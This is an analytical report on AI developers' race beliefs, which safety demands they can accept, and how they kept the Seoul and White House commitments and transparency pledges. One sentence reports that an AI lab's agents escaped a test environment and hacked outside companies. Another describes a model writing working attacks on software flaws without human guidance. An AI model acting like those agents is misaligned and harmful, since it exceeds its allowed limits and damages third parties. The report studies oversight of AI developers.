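# Designing safety demands that AI developers locked in a race can accept

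## What do AI developers believe about the race, and which demands does that rule out?

A safety demand is a request that an AI company lower the risk of severe harm from its models. Campaigners, scientists, governments and the companies' own employees make such demands. Some want a company to stop building more powerful models, while others want it to publish its test results, let outsiders check its work, or sign joint promises with its competitors. Companies commonly object to the more burdensome demands by arguing that whoever slows down alone hands the lead to rivals who may be less careful. Some campaigners have responded by writing demands that a company can meet while still believing this.

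### The developers and the prize

The demands apply mainly to frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts four American companies at the top: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Chinese developers are narrowing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

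These companies expect most of the rewards to go to whoever leads. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue that year was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, but growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz linked the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. Revenue still rose 45% in the quarter, according to figures in his *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). This suggests that the leader gains more than its rivals but falls some way short of taking the whole market.

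Large commitments to buy computing power make leading the race more valuable to a developer. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Mills noted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company with bills that large needs customers to keep choosing its models. Anthropic told prospective investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities might then outpace its safety measures.

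Besides money, the leader hopes to win influence over safety standards and a geopolitical advantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company sets the standard for safety because rivals copy the practices that attract its recruits and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described asking new hires to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had brought them to Anthropic. He wrote that those companies then took much more interest in the practice, and that a company in front "can pull others upward with more force". Amodei also holds that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

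### The race belief, and where it is weak

The race belief is that a developer who slows down alone loses ground to rivals and makes the world no safer. Its fullest official statement is in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the company's framework for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave a "collective action problem" as the reason. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one of them paused to add protections while the others carried on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe than if it had kept going. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what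 it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and declined to commit to doing the latter on its own.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns. More than 1,200 employees at companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a 2026 petition for an international slowdown. According to Axios, the signers blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any one company to slow down.

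None of this means that developers oppose slowing down together. Anthropic had said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, in a post that Scientific American quoted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Martin compared the companies' view to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all lose if all defect.

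The belief combines several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. One claim is that a developer that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic conceded in the RSP that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so this claim is a forecast. Two short pauses in 2026 give it little support. OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, an incident it disclosed in July. Yet in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers and users intend). Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

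That rise is weak evidence. A share price on one morning reflects investors' guesses, not how much ground a company has lost to Google or OpenAI, and Amodei announced the delay in the same essay where he asked for laws to bind his rivals too. AI stocks had fallen in September, when the heads of several companies called for a general slowdown. Still, a developer that believed every week was decisive would be very unlikely to volunteer a six-week delay. Developers' belief about the race is plausible for a long or open-ended stop but doubtful for a short one.

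The further claim that losing ground makes the world less safe holds only if the company is more careful than whoever overtakes it and does something useful with its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, doubts the second condition and estimates that Anthropic would have less than a month of lead to use for safety work when it mattered. CA23 does grant that commercial success brings influence over policy. Amodei allows that a company can raise its rivals' standards from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if second place will do, the safety case for being first is weaker, and that a company racing for first place gives the others a reason to race too. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise traces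 the "race-like dynamic" to the rift between OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, the developers helped create the race that each of them cites as a fact about the world.

Competition from China is the hardest part of the belief to dismiss, because no American company can bind a Chinese one. Yet Amodei's position on China is milder than the slogan. In Mowshowitz's summary, the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back by other means, such as export controls. Someone with that view could accept a delay of some months but is unlikely to accept an indefinite halt.

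Shareholders do not simply force developers to move fast, either. Anthropic's founders, for example, have more freedom to give up revenue than most executives. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects alongside those of its stockholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, also sets aside 50.1% of the ordinary stockholder vote for an entity that the founders own. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) included the possibility that some investors would value the stock less because of this freedom.

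### When a developer can accept a demand

A simple condition separates the demands that a developer holding the race belief can accept from those it will refuse. It can accept a demand when

*g* × *v* < *R* + *S* + *L* + *D*

Here *g* is the lead the developer expects to lose to rivals, measured for instance in weeks, and *v* is the value it places on each week. On the other side are the gains: reputation (*R*), the goodwill of staff (*S*), legal safety (*L*) and lower risk of disaster (*D*). Suppose a company with Anthropic's revenue, about $1.3 billion a week, values each week of lead at a tenth of that. A demand that sets it back three weeks then has to bring gains worth about $400 million. The one-tenth is invented for illustration, and no company is known to do the calculation this neatly, but developers do argue about these quantities.

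The value *v* includes whatever the developer thinks its lead does for safety. A company that sincerely considers itself the careful one therefore has an extra reason to refuse, because it thinks losing ground would hurt the world as well as itself. *D* depends on what other developers do. If a careful developer stops and reckless ones do not, then by the reasoning in the RSP the risk may go up, which would make *D* negative.

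Staff goodwill probably matters more in this industry than in most. Amodei's story about recruits describes goodwill helping a company, but losing it can also hurt one. In 2026, several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic, and one former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Bad publicity among the general public has less force. It hurts consumer brands when shoppers can switch to a near-identical product, but buyers of frontier models choose largely on capability and find few substitutes of equal strength. Large customers are a partial exception. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic had warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

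The condition sorts five common demands as follows.

Developers are least likely to accept a demand to stop alone. Campaigners who make this demand are asking for a unilateral commitment, a promise that holds whatever rivals do. A developer that stopped would lose a lot of ground to its rivals, with no obvious limit to the loss, and it doubts that stopping would lower the risk at all.

A conditional pause is a demand to stop if rivals stop. If every major developer halts, none loses ground to the others and the risk does fall. Until then, the promise requires developers to give up almost nothing. But a developer has to believe that its rivals have stopped and will stay stopped, and any doubt about that raises *g* again.

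Developers can accept an industry-wide pledge, a set of promises that many of them sign, to the extent that they expect each other to keep it. A company that keeps a strict pledge while others ignore it has in effect committed unilaterally. Vague wording reduces that risk and makes the pledge easier to sign.

Publishing information takes staff time and reveals some secrets, but a developer can withhold the most valuable ones. Anthropic's RSP commits it to publishing regular Risk Reports on its models whatever its rivals do, though it can redact information such as details of its training methods.

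Admitting outside evaluators exposes more than publishing a report, since they see what the report leaves out. It still puts a developer at only a small disadvantage in the race, as long as the evaluators keep its trade secrets confidential and have no power to stop its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, without waiting for other developers to do the same.

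Amodei's September essay is a fair check on the sorting because it arranges his proposals by who would have to join. The first was admitting evaluators, which Anthropic would do on its own. The next was limiting the speed of progress, which needed the other companies in democratic countries and, in some forms, the help of governments. The last step needed China. Mowshowitz found the same division in the share filing, where Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities on its own.

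In November Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The aim was to restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. Acting alone, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Some of the difference may reflect the caution of a first trial, but much of it is what one would expect from a company that wants a rule and fears following it alone.

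### Three tests of effect

A demand that developers accept may still do no good. To help judge this, the table shows whether each of the five demands, if the developer keeps its word, would change what the developer publishes, what it does before training or releasing a model (such as running tests or adding safeguards), and when or whether it builds a model.

| Demand | What it publishes | What it does before training or release | When and whether it builds |
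|---|---|---|---|
| Stop alone | Little | Little, beyond the stop itself | Yes, at once |
| Stop if rivals stop | Little | Little until rivals stop | Yes, once rivals stop |
| Sign a common pledge | If the text requires it | If the text requires it | Only if the text includes a rule for stopping |
| Admit outside evaluators | Perhaps, if they may report publicly | Yes, if the developer acts on their findings | Only if someone holds a model back because of them |
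| Publish information | Yes | Only if readers or regulators respond | Only if readers or regulators respond |

A change counts in a demand's favour only if the developer would not have made it anyway, which is often hard to establish. Anthropic's six-week delay passes the third test as an event. It came after public protests against the company's work on recursive self-improvement and eleven days after Amodei appeared at the Nasdaq for its listing, but he described the delay as proactive. It is unclear how much credit the protesters deserve.

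The main worry about acceptable demands is that the easier they are to accept, the less they may change. Building a model later is the most obvious way to lose ground, so a demand that lets a developer keep its position will usually leave its schedule alone. Rival-dependent commitments, which bind a developer only if named or described rivals do the same, might avoid this problem. If all the leading developers slow by six months, every model arrives six months later and none of them falls behind the others. But a developer that is confident its rivals will never meet the condition can sign such a commitment without giving anything up.

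## Did companies keep the safety pledge they signed together in Seoul?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the same safety pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy like Anthropic's RSP, before the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Twelve of the twenty had published one by the end of 2025. The frameworks vary widely in quality, and no signatory is publicly known to have held back a model because of a limit it set under the pledge.

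### What the companies promised

AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. The UK government added four more on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit: NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

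The promises fall under three outcomes. To manage risk, the companies agreed to assess their models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and to explain how they would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". To be accountable, they agreed to keep these promises and to assign staff and resources to the work. To be transparent, they agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out the promises and how outsiders were involved in checking them.

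The promise to stop goes well beyond disclosure. It is a capability-triggered commitment, which means a company must add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a stated level of ability, whatever rivals do. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would pose an intolerable risk. It then tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous biology questions, and assesses the risk again. It can release the model if it judges the remaining risk tolerable, but otherwise it has to stop.

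The company makes all of these judgments itself. It can change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons, and it can withhold sensitive commercial information. The promises cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind could argue that none of its models are covered.

### Why a developer in a race could sign

Developers gave up very little of their lead by signing, because every signatory had promised the same kind of document by the same date. The leaders gave up even less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted safety frameworks, and the pledge drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation.

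The list of signatories also partly answered the objection that Western restraint helps China. The Chinese government did not sign other governments' Seoul declaration, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' pledge. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), the law firm Freshfields considered the participation of both American and Chinese companies particularly significant. The Gulf signatories extended the pledge to another region with its own ambitions in AI.

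Each company could also choose its own thresholds, and these differ a good deal. METR, the research group that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, published the fullest comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a novice using its model with one using only the tools available in 2021. G42 considers whether a model could enable someone with introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. Cohere's framework mostly concerns harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are serious but far short of the catastrophes that worried the governments at Seoul.

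The pledge was easier to sign because companies could choose their own thresholds and no one can fine them for breaking it. But neither feature helps with the race when it matters most, which is when a company's model crosses its threshold and no safeguard is good enough. That company has to stop alone, while a rival with a higher threshold carries on. A developer that holds the race belief has a reason to set its threshold high, or to revise it when a model comes close. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed at Seoul to work towards shared thresholds before the Paris summit. When METR compared the companies' frameworks in December 2025, each company still had its own thresholds.

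### Who published a framework, and when

The table groups the twenty signatories by what they had published when METR updated its comparison in December 2025.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Published after Seoul and by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version in August 2025 | xAI |
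| Had published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

At most twelve companies met the pledge's deadline, and xAI met it only nominally. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the more complete version came six months late, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

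Eight days after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories on the whole pledge, a stricter test than whether a document existed. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component, including Meta, which did have a framework. Six companies received an F, which is also the number of original signatories missing from METR's list.

Very little changed after the deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent check, covers nine leading developers, seven of them Seoul signatories. On 3 June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework. Mistral has signed a European code of practice that requires developers of the most capable models to give regulators a framework, so it may have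 an unpublished one. IBM or Samsung could plausibly say that they do not build frontier models, but Z.ai would find that harder because the institute chose companies for its index largely by how well their models ranked.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, though neither had five signatories from other countries. Chinese industry had also made its own pledge in December 2024, when seventeen developers signed a set of AI Safety Commitments through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. They promised to build systems for managing risk across the whole life of a model and to define "realistic safety risk baselines", as quoted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). This resembles the Seoul promise,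 but a "realistic" baseline is a softer standard than intolerable risk. By June 2026, none of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) had published a framework.

This weakens the pledge as an answer to the race belief. An American developer seeking reassurance about its Chinese rivals got three signatures from Seoul but no documents to compare with its own.

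### How good the frameworks are

On the day the pledge was announced, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, called it "the best possible commitment short of all committing to a specific RSP" (*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, 2024). Stein-Perlman also worried that people paid almost no attention to what such documents contained or whether companies followed them. Several groups have since read these documents closely.

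The simplest test is whether a framework contains what the pledge required. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), so fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had written down the core of what they promised. Cohere's framework had none of the three. xAI and Amazon set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

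Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used a much more demanding test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for the decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

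The 18% median is less damning than it sounds, because companies were scored against practices that airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored whether a commitment appears on paper, not how well a company carries it out. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already promise. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%.

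The race is a poor excuse for that gap, because each missing commitment has already been made by at least one rival. The gap is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and a company that copied its best peers would score 75%. Only Anthropic had documented something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Appointing a risk officer and involving internal auditors would take a developer very little time, but it might give someone inside the company the standing to argue for a delay.

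The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside specialists to grade each company using evidence from public documents and a survey. The specialists gave letter grades in six areas, using their own judgment instead of fixed weights, and the institute averaged them. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute's overall grades partly reflect whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but the framework grades do not.

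Among the companies with lower grades, signing the Seoul pledge without publishing a safety framework made no visible difference to how a company compared with non-signatories. Z.ai signed but published nothing, and got a D-, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which never signed. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which didn't, both got an F. The panel did give companies a little credit for signing safety commitments.

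A good framework is also useful only if the company follows it, and it is often unclear whether companies do, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The paper found that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that most of the safeguards in its policy were in operation. Two years after Seoul, the institute still listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as implementing theirs. The institute could not independently verify any of this.

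Some lapses were easier to see. In Seoul, the companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Three months earlier, the magazine had covered a dispute over Google's missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all signatories, have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Seoul text lets a company revise its approach if it explains why, so revising a framework does not in itself break the pledge. But a framework that no longer contains a firm promise to stop is much harder to reconcile with the pledge, because signatories promised in Seoul to stop with no exception for what rivals do.

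### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the year before Seoul, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that were broader and vaguer than the Seoul pledge. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that hold a trained model) from theft, label AI-generated content and research social harms. The commitments did not require a company to define an intolerable risk or to stop building a model.

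In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. One indicator was whether a company had set up rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A company scored a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it met an indicator. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group and had much less time.

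Companies scored lowest by far on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed about themselves, so a zero does not show that a company left its models unprotected. A company may have good reasons not to disclose its defences, and some of the eleven do little model development of their own. But a promise puts very little pressure on a company if outsiders cannot tell whether it has been kept, and Wang and colleagues found that no one had set up a way to monitor the White House commitments. They recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to the companies that sign them and open to public verification.

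The Seoul pledge did better on one of these points because signatories had to produce a named document by a fixed date, so a watchdog could publish grades within days of the deadline. The promises that would slow a company down were still as hard to check as those made to the White House. An outsider can see that a framework exists, but usually cannot see whether a model came close to a threshold or how the company responded.

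Mostly the same companies did well under the Seoul pledge and the White House commitments. The six highest scorers on the White House commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were then the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All six have published safety frameworks. IBM and Inflection AI signed both pledges but have not published one. This suggests that a company's resources and existing interest in safety matter at least as much as the text it signs.

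### What Seoul added

Three of the twelve frameworks existed before the Seoul summit, so the pledge prompted nine at most. The timing suggests that it prompted most of those nine. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025. METR had counted all twelve by March, so at least seven probably appeared within about three months, on either side of the Paris deadline. None followed in the next nine months. Companies would probably have published frameworks at a steadier rate if the practice had simply been spreading.

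European law is the main alternative explanation for why companies published safety frameworks. By early 2025, officials were drafting a code of practice that would require frameworks from developers of the most capable models, and some companies may have published theirs to prepare for it. But the draft required companies to make a framework available to regulators, while the Seoul pledge required them to publish one. Some companies would probably have published without either. A reasonable guess is that the pledge led to five to eight public frameworks that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

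Few of the nine companies that published frameworks after Seoul matter for the race, since only Meta and xAI appear in the Future of Life Institute's index of leading developers. Meta's case is the more encouraging. The reviewers praised how it models threats but thought it handled chemical and biological risks inadequately, and the institute recorded most of its safeguards as in operation. xAI's framework sets thresholds but has no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release, and the reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI (2025) described the December 2025 version as complying with a new Californian law on frontier AI, so the Seoul pledge is no longer its only reason to have a framework.

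By the tests in the previous section, the pledge changed what several companies publish. It may also have changed what some of them do before a release, since most of the frameworks commit a company to testing its models for dangerous abilities. But the companies with the most capable models had written such commitments before they signed.

### Has a threshold ever stopped a model?

The closest case is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute gives it as an example of AI crossing thresholds that companies themselves judged too consequential for release without robust restrictions. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend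 it, citing national security.

Mythos shows that a developer in the race will restrict a valuable product when it considers the danger serious enough, but it is poor evidence for the Seoul pledge. The institute does not connect the restriction to a threshold set under the pledge, and Anthropic had published its own thresholds eight months before Seoul. The order to suspend Fable 5 is also poor evidence, because it came from a government using its legal powers. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 is poor evidence too, since Amodei called it proactive, which suggests that no threshold forced it.

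The thresholds may have had an influence even without a public case. They are meant to trigger safeguards first and a halt only if those fail. OpenAI's framework, for example, rules out releasing a model with "High" capabilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A company that spent three extra weeks on safeguards for this reason would have kept its promise, and outsiders might never hear of it.

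But the company that wants to release the model employs the people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

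## What do low-cost demands for transparency obtain?

Developers can meet a transparency demand by disclosing information, without changing what they build. Governments, campaigners and employees have asked for reports on new models, reports on a company's overall risks, and freedom for staff to speak about safety. Developers have met many of these demands, though often late or in part. It is much harder to find a case where something a company published led anyone to change or delay a model.

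### What publishing costs a developer

A developer that can withhold its most valuable secrets gives up almost none of its lead by publishing a safety report. Companies run most of the tests anyway, because they need the results to decide which safeguards a model should have. Beyond that, publishing only takes staff time and causes some embarrassment when the results are poor.

The burden stays this small only if the report does not delay the release. Google published its first document on the safety of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model 22 days after releasing the model. A rule against releasing a model without a report could have delayed the release by three weeks, a real loss in a close race. If staff write the report during the final tests, it causes almost no delay.

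Disclosure can also leave a company worse off than rivals that stay silent. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, saw "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while those that do nothing escape it. Published results also show rivals how close they are to the leader, and some theoretical work suggests that this knowledge can worsen a race.

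### Reports on a new model

Developers use model cards and system cards to describe a model's abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2019, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023. Governments then asked for similar reports in the White House commitments and the Seoul pledge.

By 2025, the leading developers usually published some safety information, but not always on time. According to TIME, OpenAI released its Deep Research tool that February without a safety report and published one 22 days later, though it had a report ready on the day it released GPT-5. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the model's release, but TIME still described it as missing on 29 August.

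The content varied even more. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) counted eight pages on severe risks in Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only half a page on outside evaluations. Another developer's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations.

Some of the gaps came from how companies defined their terms. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release while offering it free to the public. When Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on hard problems, it argued that its safety framework did not require a new assessment. A demand for a report with every new frontier model lets the company decide which models count as new, frontier, or released.

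### Reports on a company's overall risk

A system card usually appears when a model goes on sale, which may be too late to warn anyone about risks from the company's internal use of the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began in February 2026, are broader than system cards.

Anthropic promises to publish a new Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the company's public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. If the company finds that an internal model is much riskier than anything it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The company must also explain why its models' benefits justify their risks, and record any noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time.

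One requirement concerns the race belief. Suppose Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to the danger from its rivals' models. Executives could otherwise make this argument in an interview, but the requirement makes them defend it in writing. The report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of its rivals, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report.

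Google now covers some of the same topics in its reports on individual models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of how far AI is automating AI research and of the risk that people lose control of a model.

### Letting employees speak

Employees can reveal problems that a company leaves out of its reports, unless their contracts stop them. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Within days, OpenAI promised not to take back the equity and began releasing most former employees from the ban on criticising it.

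Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed in June with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

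In a 2025 campaign, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, asked companies only to publish their whistleblowing policies so that staff and outsiders could judge them. By July of that year, OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its policy in full.

Anthropic's RSP now includes some of the measures requested in the 2024 letter. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that the clause exists. But the RSP does not provide a channel to regulators, and it does not permit staff to reveal confidential information if the internal process fails.

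These promises put a company at almost no disadvantage in a race, because letting its staff complain doesn't slow it down. The request to protect confidential disclosures has made less progress, probably because a developer might fear that an employee would reveal a training method along with a safety problem.

### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It advertised that the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins" but published no safety results. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google would publish a model card once the model was ready for its production launch.

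The first card, published on 16 April, was only a few pages long, and an AI governance expert called it "meager". On 28 April, Google expanded it to 17 pages and reported that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them. In the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. A longer report came out in late June.

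PauseAI, a group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. It asked for far less than a moratorium. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (PauseAI, 2025) describes the request as "just that Google honour the promises they've already made". PauseAI volunteers also emailed their members of parliament, asking them to sign an open letter.

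The group's British branch published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, on 29 August. Sixty politicians had signed by then and 63 did so eventually. They were 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge and asked it to:

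- define a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models;
- state which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including the Seoul pledge, and that its models underwent rigorous checks. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model report, which gave Google some room to argue that it was keeping the pledge. Google also told TIME that the model had been tested by Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), though AISI received it only after the public release. By the day the letter came out, the campaign had therefore obtained part of its third request, but only for this model.

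Google's practice on later models was uneven.

| Model | Release | Safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Nothing at release; a short card after 22 days; longer documents in April and June |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | A model card and test results at release |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgrade) | Early 2026 | Nothing at release; Google said it had run extra tests and would share them |
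| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | A card with a brief summary of the severe-risk tests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026, to a limited group | A report of more than 90 pages, dated October |

Gemini 3 Pro was the clearest improvement. A reader's comment on the newsletter thezvi credited Google with publishing safety results alongside the model this time. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an organiser's account of the campaign, reports that AISI also had access before release. Google still did not do everything the letter had asked. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to the outside testers only as third-party evaluators in the sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A month later, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of Gemini 3.

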